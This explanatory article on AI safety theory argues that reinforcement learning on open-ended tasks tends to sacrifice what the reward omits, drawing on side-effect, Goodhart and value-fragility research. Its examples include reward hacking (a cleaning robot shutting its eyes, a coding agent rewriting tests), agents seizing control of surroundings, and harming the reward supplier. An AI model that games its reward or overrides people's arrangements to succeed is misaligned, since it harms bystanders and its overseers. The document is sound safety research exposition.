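# Why reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks is expected to produce goal-seeking that ignores side effects

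## What reinforcement learning rewards and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for what it did. An algorithm then adjusts the agent so that highly scored behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have used the method to control robots and to build programs that play backgammon and Go. In the 2020s they began using it to turn language models into assistants, and then into agents that write software or carry out research.

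Whatever reward a designer chooses will depend on some features of the world and not on others. For example, a robot may earn points for moving a box but none for leaving the furniture undamaged. A long-standing argument in AI safety holds that if training pushes hard enough towards the rewarded result, and the agent has enough freedom in how it gets there, it will sacrifice things people care about but left out of the reward wherever doing so helps achieve that result. Researchers disagree about how well this argument applies to the neural networks that companies train today.

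The worry is much older than reinforcement learning. In Greek myth, King Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, gets his wish, and can no longer eat or drink. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, applied the idea to machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) retells the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until it nearly drowns him, and W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. It also describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt must make certain beforehand that "the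 purpose put into the machine" is what they want.

### States, actions and return

The usual formalism is the Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, a full description of the situation. The agent takes an action $a_t$, the environment moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives the reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state; in modern systems it is a neural network. One run leaves behind a sequence of states, actions and rewards, the trajectory. With the reward fixed by state and action, its probability is

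$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Training changes only $\pi$ in this product. The laws of the environment stay as they are.

To compare trajectories one needs a single number for each. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_0 = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}.$$

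The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as present ones. Discounting also favours reaching rewards sooner. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that reaches a reward of 1 in 15 steps has a return of $0.99^{15} \approx 0.86$, and one that takes 17 steps has a return of 0.84.

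Because the policy and the environment may both involve chance, training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average of $G_0$ over the trajectories the policy produces. A feature of the world can affect this average only if $R$ depends on it directly or if it changes how soon and how reliably the agent collects reward for something else.

### Open-ended and bounded tasks

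An open-ended task lets the agent choose among many methods, and the agent can always raise its score or make success more certain. In Wiener's bottle factory, for example, only physical limits cap output, and a manager can raise it by buying machines, skipping maintenance or draining the local river for cooling water. Sorting a hundred numbers, by contrast, is a bounded task, because the program returns one list and no further effort improves the score once that list is in order.

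Many tasks that look bounded are less so, because whether a task is open-ended depends on what the agent can do as well as on the reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 if a box stands at the far wall at the end of an hour, and 0 otherwise. The reward cannot exceed 1, but the expected return is the probability of success (discounting aside), and a robot at 97% might get to 98% by checking the box again, or by locking the door so that nobody moves the box.

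Open-endedness in this sense doesn't depend on how long a task lasts. An episodic task stops at a terminal state and a continual one can go on forever, but even an hour-long episode gives an agent time to cause side effects, such as locking a door. This sense also differs from a common usage in work on language models, where "open-ended" describes tasks without a clear right answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a paper on scoring such models, applies the term to tasks "where correctness is not binary". By that definition, writing a sonnet is open-ended and programming is not. But programming tends to leave more room for side effects, since a programming agent may have a command line, a network connection and many ways to get its tests to pass.

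### The box and the vase

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the standard illustration of the argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, they write, it will probably knock over the vase.

Suppose, using Murphy's numbers, that delivery earns a reward of 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the straight path through the vase takes 15 steps while the path around it takes 17. The return is 0.86 for the straight path and 0.84 for the path around. Breaking the vase doesn't change either return, so the agent takes the straight path for an advantage of 0.02. If the path around were shorter, the agent would take it, and the vase would survive only by luck. Amodei and colleagues write that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses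 indifference about the others, and that an agent optimising it may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in the task.

A designer who has thought of the vase can easily fix this case by subtracting 0.1 from the reward if the vase breaks, so that going around it earns more. But the agent could do many other kinds of damage. Amodei and colleagues mention shorted electrical sockets and damaged walls, and doubt that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. For each one, the designer has to foresee the harm, have some way to detect it, and set a penalty that is the right size relative to the task. A penalty of 0.01 for breaking the vase would change nothing. The designer wanted something closer to "move the box, within common-sense limits on everything else", and the second half of that is the hard part to write as a formula.

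In a footnote they compare this with the frame problem, an old difficulty in logic-based AI. A programmer can state what an action changes, for instance that pushing a box changes the box's position. But it doesn't follow logically that the walls keep their colour or that the lamp stays on. The programmer has to add that separately, and nearly every action leaves far more unchanged than it changes. The footnote presents the comparison only as an intuition, and the frame problem does differ in that it concerns what will stay the same, while the vase problem concerns what should. In both, though, the part of the world that somebody wanted to describe is small, and the rest is too big to list.

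Indifference to side effects does not by itself make them harmful, since some would be neutral and a few welcome. Amodei and colleagues expect them to be negative on average because the status quo may already reflect what people want. Somebody put the vase where it is, and a change that ignores people's arrangements is more likely to spoil them than to improve them. This is plausible for an office but less obviously true of a place nobody has arranged. To show that an agent would systematically sacrifice what its reward omits, and not just damage it occasionally, the argument needs the further premise that the omitted things compete with the task for something. A later theorem on omitted attributes makes this premise exact. Amodei and colleagues also point out that side effects are similar across tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both leave the furniture standing.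 They therefore hope for a general remedy, such as an impact penalty, which reduces the reward when the agent changes the world more than the task requires.

### Two senses of "unmodelled"

The vase could be called "unmodelled" in two senses. It may be missing from the reward function, or from the agent's picture of the world, meaning whatever information the agent has about the consequences of actions and about what people would mind.

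The formalism separates the transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ from the reward function $R(s, a)$. Murphy describes model-based agents, which learn both and use them together to plan. Such an agent could accurately predict that the next state contains a broken vase and still compute the same reward as for a state with the vase intact.

Some side effects occur because a machine's knowledge of the world is incomplete or wrong. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, and gives examples from deployed machines. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and locked onto it. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that would not move, because the cars' software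 lacked the information that a car can edge forward and startle the birds. The developers fixed this by adding the missing information.

If a car's objective is only to minimize travel time, driving fast is optimal even when it means speeding through puddles and soaking pedestrians. More information about the physics of splashing would not change that as long as the objective doesn't penalize soaking pedestrians.

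Saisubramanian and colleagues classify all of these as incomplete knowledge, because they define an agent's model to include which outcomes are undesirable. They recognize that this category covers different cases. For example, they note that a robot may observe the scratch it has made on a wall without knowing that the scratch is unwanted, and so may not try to avoid making another.

An agent may foresee that it will cause damage, and know that people would object, while its reward takes no account of either. Better knowledge prevents damage that an agent causes only because it didn't foresee it, but doesn't by itself prevent damage that the reward ignores. A more detailed picture of the world may even help the agent find more ways to earn reward that harm something people value. A sufficiently intelligent robot may well know better than to break a vase in its path, as people often reply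 to that example, but this leaves open whether its training gives that knowledge any weight in what it does.

### Side effects and reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues trace both side effects and reward hacking to a wrong objective function, one that leads to harm when maximized, even with perfect learning and unlimited data. An agent causes a side effect when it damages something else while completing its task, and it hacks its reward when it earns a high score in a way that defeats the task's purpose.

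"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a fictional cleaning robot that can earn reward without doing what its designer wanted. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it can shut its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans, it can make messes to clean. If the designer scores it by how much cleaning fluid it uses, as a proxy objective (a measurable stand-in for a clean office), it can pour bleach down the drain. A rough way to tell this kind of reward hacking from a side effect is to ask whether the designer, looking at the task alone, would agree that the agent had done it. The cleaning robot fails this test because the office is still dirty. A robot told to move a box across the room passes if the box gets there, so any damage it does on the way is a side effect. The man with the monkey's paw also suffered a side effect, because he did receive the £200 he wished for.

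Writers differ on where to draw the line between reward hacking and side effects. Murphy classes the paperclip maximiser, Nick Bostrom's imagined agent that turns the whole world into a paperclip factory, as reward hacking because its designer forgot to specify constraints such as not killing people. Under Amodei and colleagues' division, it looks more like an enormous side effect, because the agent really does make the paperclips its designer wanted. Some acts would be both. Amodei and colleagues worry about an agent that coerces or harms the person who supplies its reward, which would corrupt the reward and injure someone.

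Still, the distinction between gaming a reward and ignoring side effects is useful, because measuring the task more accurately can prevent only the first. With a better measure of cleanliness, a cleaning robot can't earn reward by shutting its eyes to the mess, but a robot moving a box may still break a vase however accurately the box's position is measured. Evidence of one problem is also weaker evidence of the other than it may seem. A coding agent that rewrites a test so that faulty code passes has cheated on its task, but this doesn't establish whether it would destroy a stranger's files to complete a task honestly.

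### How a language model comes to have a reward

The examples so far are robots, and for a long time the argument was about agents that learned from reward alone. Language models are trained with reinforcement learning only after a great deal of other training. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In the formalism, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the network is the policy.

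Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns only to predict the next token in a huge body of text, with no reward for accomplishing anything. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes pretraining on 20 trillion tokens, the first 15 trillion chosen mainly for variety and the last 5 trillion for quality. The text included web pages, code, mathematics, law and academic writing. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then usually fine-tune it on examples of requests and good responses.

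Next, historically, came reinforcement learning from human feedback. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a survey of eight years of language models, places its breakthrough in OpenAI's InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, and in ChatGPT, which brought the approach to the public in November 2022. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ such that the probability of a person preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

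$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores. Murphy notes that developers usually add a KL penalty, $-\beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$, because a model can overfit to the reward function. This term penalizes the policy $\pi$ for moving away from the model it started from, $\pi_{ref}$, and a larger $\beta$ keeps it closer.

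The reward here is an imperfect estimate of human approval, but it covers many kinds of fault. A rater can mark an answer down for being rude, dangerous or false even if nobody listed those faults in advance.

Outcome reward depends only on the result, not on how the model reached it. In mathematics a program compares the final answer with the known solution, and in coding it runs a set of tests. The reward is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it had trained this way on mathematics and coding problems, starting from a strong base model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such verifiable rewards as the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of many training runs, Verma (2026) writes that fine-tuning on examples first teaches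 form, preference training then teaches taste using a learned judge, and verifiable rewards finally teach judgment using a program. Checking by program does not guarantee good results, and Verma mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, shows how an outcome reward reaches individual actions. For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts, often about eight. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. The update therefore raises the probability of everything the model wrote in a successful attempt, including any step that did damage the tests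 could not detect. Over many attempts, harmful steps that don't affect success appear at about the same rate in successes and failures, so the increases and decreases in their probability roughly cancel. Harmful steps that make success more likely appear more often in successes, so their probability rises overall.

A model that only writes out a proof can damage little, but that changes once it can use tools. It may then issue commands and receive their output for many turns before a program scores the end state. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that by mid-2026 developers were evaluating their flagship models mainly on long tasks of this sort and on economically valuable work. Where no program can check the result, some developers have another language model grade it against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. A rubric can cover more than whether the task succeeded, but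 it still covers only what someone included in it.

Few developers train on task success alone. NVIDIA put safety and chat environments into the same reinforcement learning stage as code and agent tasks, so some of the reward in that stage came from things other than completing a task. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this is true of other models. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, developers who release a research agent typically include its policy and training data but not a reward specification that others could rerun.

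## The classical view: optimising an incomplete objective sacrifices what it omits

According to the classical argument, side effects will be systematic, not limited to chance cases such as a robot breaking a vase that happens to stand on its shortest path. Stuart Russell gave the best-known short version of this argument in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimises a function of $n$ variables but the objective depends on only $k$ of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

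Optimising an incomplete objective often sacrifices what it omits, but it need not if the two don't compete. Suppose a factory's objective counts its output $x$ but ignores the water $z$ left in the river, and each can range from 0 to 10. If making the goods needs no water, any plan with $x = 10$ is optimal whatever the value of $z$, so the factory might leave the river alone. But if output and river draw on the same supply, so that $x + z \le 10$, the only optimal plan is $x = 10$ and $z = 0$, because leaving any water in the river reduces the output the factory can achieve.

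The companion website to If Anyone Builds It, a book on AI risk, connects Russell's remark with the fundamental theorem of linear programming in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* When the objective and all the constraints are linear, and a best solution exists, at least one best solution normally lies at a corner of the region of possible solutions. This is a good reason to expect extreme values of the variables that the objective counts, but a weaker reason to expect them of the others. In the factory that needs no water, a full river and an empty one are both corners and give the same output, so maximising output favours an empty river only if leaving water in it would reduce output.

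### Attributes that share a budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalised this competition as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, each of which people want more of. A person's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Resources limit which states are possible, so the model includes a constraint $C(s) \le 0$. $C$ is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, which means that more of any attribute uses up some of a common budget. Each attribute also has a minimum value $b_i$.

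The designer cannot list everything, so the robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only $J < L$ attributes and strictly increases with each of them. The robot then moves the world through possible states, by any route, until the proxy approaches its highest attainable value. If the world settles at some state $s^*$, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there (Theorem 1).

1. Suppose that at $s^*$ some omitted attribute $k$ is still above its floor.
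2. Lower $k$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. This frees some of the budget, because $C$ rises strictly with $k$, and it leaves the proxy unchanged, because the proxy doesn't depend on $k$.
3. Spend the freed budget on an attribute $j$ that the proxy does count. Since $C$ is continuous, some small increase $\delta$ will fit.
4. The proxy is now higher than it was at $s^*$. So $s^*$ was not the state with the highest proxy, and the robot would not have settled there.

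This argument doesn't depend on the relative sizes of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. A huge loss in $k$ is worth accepting for a tiny gain in $j$, just as the robot in the last section broke a vase for an advantage of 0.02. The robot doesn't need any aim concerning $k$ for this to happen.

The proof assumes that every omitted attribute draws on the same budget as something the proxy counts. Money, land, energy and working hours are good examples of such shared budgets. The assumption doesn't hold for a painting in another building if the agent is a robot that can only push boxes around one room, because the robot can't use the painting to help move the boxes. It would fit better if the agent could sell the painting and hire movers. The assumption therefore becomes more realistic as an agent has more means to choose from, which is one reason the argument concerns open-ended tasks.

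### From depletion to loss

Driving the omitted attributes to their minimum is not always harmful. Suppose that $x + y \le 5$, that neither quantity can be negative, that true utility is $x + 2y$, and that the proxy counts only $y$. The robot ends at $x = 0$ and $y = 5$, where utility is 10, the maximum possible. Omitting $x$ does no harm here because a unit of resources always adds more utility when it goes to $y$. The argument that depletion leads to harm has to assume that the omitted attributes become more valuable as they run out.

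Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designer cares about advertising revenue ($A$), the quality of engagement ($B$), the diversity of content ($C$) and the well-being of the community ($D$), and utility is the sum $U = A + B + C + D$. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so $A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100$. Revenue is easy to measure but community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer rewards only $A + B$.

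A starting point of $(5, 5, 5, 5)$ uses the whole budget and gives $U = 20$. $A + B$ is highest when the whole budget goes to those two, at $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$ each, leaving nothing for diversity or well-being. This change raises the proxy from 10 to 14.1 and lowers utility from 20 to 14.1.

This starting point makes the argument look stronger than it is, though, because 20 is the most the budget allows, so any change makes things worse. In the original example, the system begins with a chronological or random feed, which is high in diversity and well-being but low in revenue, so the table below starts from $(3, 3, 6, 6)$ instead. It assumes that $A$ and $B$ rise together while $C$ and $D$ fall together.

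| $A$ and $B$, each | $C$ and $D$, each | Proxy $A + B$ | Utility $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide at first, so a designer who checked early would be pleased with it. Most of the damage comes near the end. The last step in the table adds only 0.14 to the proxy but removes the remaining 2 units of diversity and well-being combined.

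What drives this is the ratio that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, the extra utility from an attribute per unit of budget spent on it:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}.$$

In the example it equals $1/(2 s_i)$. At $(7, 7, 1, 1)$, a unit of budget does seven times as much good spent on diversity as on revenue, yet the system keeps moving budget from diversity to revenue.

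Theorem 2 gives the general condition for a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation "$u$-costly" if, as the proxy approaches its highest value, true utility ends up at or below $u$. They look at the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least $u$,

$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u \,\},$$

with the floors ignored. This set is compact if it is closed and bounded, which means roughly that anyone who keeps pushing the world in one direction will eventually make it either impossible or worse than $u$. The theorem states that the set is compact for every $u$ if and only if the following holds: for every $u$, every strictly increasing proxy on fewer than $L$ attributes, and every omitted attribute $k$, optimisation is $u$-costly once the floor of $k$ is low enough.

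The proof that compactness leads to harm reuses the trade from Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ contains one with the highest proxy score in that set. If the floor of $k$ leaves room, lowering $k$ a little from that state and raising $j$ a little gives a possible state with a higher score, which must lie outside the set. A robot that gets close enough to the highest possible proxy score therefore ends up with utility below $u$, and this holds for any $u$, however low.

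Compactness arises naturally from diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness holds if $U$ and $C$ are sums of separate terms for each attribute, if the sensitivity of each attribute never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, and if every attribute's cost keeps rising at some minimum rate.

### Neth's test

The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts Theorem 1 but doubts that compactness captures what goes wrong. Consider two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, with true utility $x + y$, floors at zero and the constraint

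$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The best possible state has both features at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. An agent that maximises $x$ alone drives $y$ to zero and $x$ to $\log_2 19 \approx 4.25$, so utility ends at about 4.25. This is a loss if the world began at $(3, 3)$, with utility 6, but a small gain if it began at $(2, 2)$, with utility 4, even though the agent has reduced beauty to zero.

Compactness holds in both cases, so Neth considers it too weak a condition. The theorem guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough, and here the floor is high enough to prevent it. If we lower the floor of $y$ to −10, the agent gives up 10 units of $y$ to gain another 0.07 of $x$, which leaves utility at about −5.7.

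Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If every state has utility of at least $u$, the set in the theorem contains everything the constraint allows, which is unbounded and so not compact. Yet an agent can surely do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things get. Neth replaces $x + y$ with $1/(1 + e^{-(x+y)})$, which ranks all states in the same order but always stays between 0 and 1. The agent ends in the same corner as before, even though compactness fails.

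Neth therefore offers two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Together with Theorem 1, this guarantees that the agent misses the best state, but not that people end up worse off than before, since the condition also holds from $(2, 2)$, where they do not. Actual Balance is stricter. It requires that at least one omitted feature is above its floor today and that losing it completely would leave the world worse than today, whatever else improved. This holds from $(3, 3)$, because no possible state with $y = 0$ has a utility above 4.25, but not from $(2, 2)$. When Actual Balance holds, proxy optimisation eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

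This seems the better way to put the argument, mainly because it replaces a topological condition with a question that people can try to answer: does the reward leave out anything whose total loss no success at the task could make up for? The answer is plainly yes for an agent that could affect a city's water supply, but it may well be no for a program that sorts files in one folder, with backups. Stating the condition does not prove that the world meets it, so the argument now depends mostly on judging whether it does. Neth defends the judgement that it does by suggesting that the world is already somewhat balanced and that there is some reason for the way things are, much as Amodei and colleagues expected the status quo to reflect what people want.

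Both theorems describe where optimisation ends but not how quickly it gets there, so an agent could do good for years before the proxy failed, or do harm immediately. The model also treats the agent as the only cause of change. In practice, other people and accidents would interfere, and an agent without enough control might never reduce anything to its minimum.

### Asking for less

A designer might hope to avoid this by setting a modest target, such as having the factory make 15 crates a day instead of as many as possible. An agent that gains nothing from a sixteenth crate would seem to have no reason to drain the river.

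In an uncertain world this doesn't quite work. Suppose the reward is $-(v - 15)^2$, where $v$ is the number of crates. Machines break and deliveries arrive late, so $v$ varies, and the expected reward is

$$E\left[-(v-15)^2\right] = -\operatorname{Var}(v) - \left(E[v] - 15\right)^2.$$

Doing the job properly makes the last term zero but leaves the variance, which the agent can reduce by building spare capacity, controlling the suppliers, or keeping out anyone who might disturb production. Control over its surroundings therefore becomes an instrumental goal. If $v$ has a standard deviation of 3 crates under ordinary management, the expected reward is −9. Tight control that cut the deviation to 0.1 would raise it to −0.01. Even though the target is ordinary, a variance this close to zero is unusual, and reaching it can require extreme values of other variables.

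A modest target makes it easier to deter the agent from interfering with other people. Once the variance is down to 0.01, no further measure can add more than 0.01 to the expected reward, so even a slight penalty for interference would stop the agent there. With a reward that grows without limit, there may always be another gain large enough to outweigh the penalty. But if there is no penalty, the agent still has a reason to sacrifice what the objective omits, even with a modest target.

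### When more training turns harmful

The recommendation system's utility rose before it fell. This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why it happens in Markov decision processes, the formalism used in the last section.

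A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so it is a linear function of them. The frequencies that some policy can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The faces exist because the laws of the environment restrict what an agent can do and because time is limited, so more time in one state means less in another. These faces act as the resource constraint. The true reward and the proxy are two directions in this space, and the angle between them measures how far they differ.

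The space is like a map on which the proxy increases due east and the true reward increases in a direction 40° north of east. Training starts in the open and heads east, and each unit of distance raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.77. Then the policy reaches a wall whose outward perpendicular points 20° north of east. The wall blocks movement due east, so the direction that now raises the proxy fastest runs along the wall, 20° east of due south. Each further unit of distance raises the proxy by 0.34 and lowers the true reward by 0.34. If the true reward had pointed only 10° north of east, it would have kept rising along the same wall.

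A decline therefore requires the angle between the two rewards to exceed the angle between the proxy and the wall's perpendicular. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy rises ever more slowly along the steepest path. This means the perpendiculars of later walls lie closer to the proxy, so a smaller error in the reward is enough to cause a decline. Optimising the same proxy more strongly is therefore riskier.

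To see how common the effect is, the researchers generated small environments such as grids, trees and random transition tables, with up to 512 states. In each, they blended pairs of random reward functions to make proxies at various distances from the true reward, then trained policies under increasing optimisation pressure. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which is common enough to worry about, though roughly four in five showed no such drop. We can infer little from this figure about rewards that people design, which are neither random nor usually so far from what the designer wants. On the other hand, even the largest of these environments gives an agent far fewer ways to trade one thing for another than a computer with a network connection does.

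Stopping training early enough avoids the decline. Karwowski and colleagues can calculate when to stop if the designer can put an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and in their experiments this prevented every drop in the true reward. But the rule has to prevent a drop for every possible true reward within that angle, so it often stops while the actual one is still rising. On average, it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment.

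A designer could also keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that utility will keep rising if, at short intervals, the designer updates the proxy to reward the attributes to which utility is currently most sensitive. The guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react, and never destroys anything unless doing so increases the proxy. Neth objects that the designer would have to measure the sensitivity of every attribute, when a proxy was needed because such things are hard to measure. Stopping when things get worse is simpler and requires less information, but someone still has to notice the decline, and some harms show up late.

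The same problem can arise when the reward is learned from people's judgements. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a learned reward as a mixture of an answer's true acceptability and a spurious part. It shows that reinforcement learning from human feedback can lower the rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in training. For example, suppose a model gives two answers equally often. People would accept the first 90% of the time and the second 60% of the time, but the reward model overvalues the second answer's confident tone. If training shifts almost all the probability to the second answer, the acceptance rate falls from 75% to about 60%.

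### Loss and catastrophe

None of this settles how bad the result would be. Falling short of the best possible state may still leave everyone better off, and a broken vase leaves them only slightly worse off. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale with two fixed points. Baseline value, $V^{\emptyset}$, is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences and has the simplest possible description. For a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

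$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1 - \eta) V^{\emptyset}.$$

At $\eta = 1$ the agent has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one. In a small grid-world example, baseline value is about 7.8 and orthogonal value is 0. Of that baseline, about 4.1 comes from the good position people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. An agent that reduced the value to 3.9 would be halfway to catastrophe.

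The paper also gives an example from the computer game Minecraft, in which players build cities out of blocks. A very short program can fill the world with random blocks or with nothing but air, destroying everything the player had built. That would still be far better than what a malicious agent could do, such as building the city the player most detests. This distinction between destruction and malice fits the classical argument, which is about indifferent agents rather than malicious ones. However, the definition only provides a scale, and does not show that any agent will score badly on it.

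Earlier in the year the same researchers had tried to prove that a capable agent would. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, and ask how much information about human preferences such a reward must contain to be safe. They set a safety threshold $V^{\dagger}$ on a scale where true reward runs from −1 to 1. Let $\epsilon$ stand for roughly the value an agent would achieve by optimising a reward unrelated to human preferences, and let $p$ be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome. Performance can stay above the threshold only if the proxy $\hat r$ carries at least this much information about the true reward $r^*$:

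$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p}\, D_{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger}) \,\|\, \mathrm{Bern}(\epsilon)\big).$$

The $D_{KL}$ term measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability $V^{\dagger}$ differs from a coin that lands heads with probability $\epsilon$. It grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ appears because any particular safe outcome will probably be unattainable, so the reward has to contain a long list of alternatives.

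For a coding agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries, which nobody could supply. But these sizes depend on the values put into the formula. With $V^{\dagger} = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, far less than a language model's training text. Terabytes per outcome would require an $\epsilon$ with trillions of zeros after the decimal point. An $\epsilon$ that small may be right if an outcome is a complete record of everything that happens, since almost every random record is worthless. It is much less obvious if people care about a limited number of features.

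The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. But someone who knows that flooding one village is bad can infer a good deal about flooding another. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of outcomes with equal value and argue that the number of alternatives would stay large, but they still treat different clusters as independent. In effect, the theorem doesn't settle how far knowledge of human values generalises. They also note that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters, which doesn't explicitly optimise any reward while it works. They leave open when such a system would be safe.

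In their model, the danger comes from competence. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world. Limiting optimisation therefore helps. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, optimising even a barely informative proxy can improve on the starting point if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to uninformed behaviour. A KL penalty on a language model works similarly, except that the starting model has already learned from human text.

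### How much weight is enough

Much of the argument depends on scarcity and strong optimisation, but Theorem 1 also assumes that the agent gives no weight to what the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent could not change the omitted attributes, a suitable proxy on the rest would rise and fall exactly with true utility. The harder case is an agent that can change the omitted attributes and gives them some weight, but too little.

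*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) shows that proxies close to human values can still be disastrous. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. An agent that agrees with them about the first three but values the crash at 1 will cause it. A single error is enough here if it falls on the worst state and optimisation is strong enough to find that state. For a continuous world, the paper proves that such a proxy can satisfy any limit on how often and how far its values differ from human ones, short of perfect agreement, because the spike of high value at the worst state can be arbitrarily narrow.

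Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that include every attribute but trade them off wrongly. On the frontier of possible states, where raising one attribute means lowering another, every point is optimal under some strictly increasing proxy. A restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might therefore serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. But Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist. They don't estimate how likely training is to produce one, they call the thin spike unnatural, and they expect most natural proxies close to human values to turn out well.

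The recommendation example roughly illustrates the effect of an ordinary mistake in the weights. Suppose the system maximises $A + B + w(C + D)$ under the same budget, where $w = 0$ gives the original proxy and $w = 1$ gives true utility.

| Weight $w$ on $C$ and $D$ | $A$ and $B$, each | $C$ and $D$, each | Utility $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |
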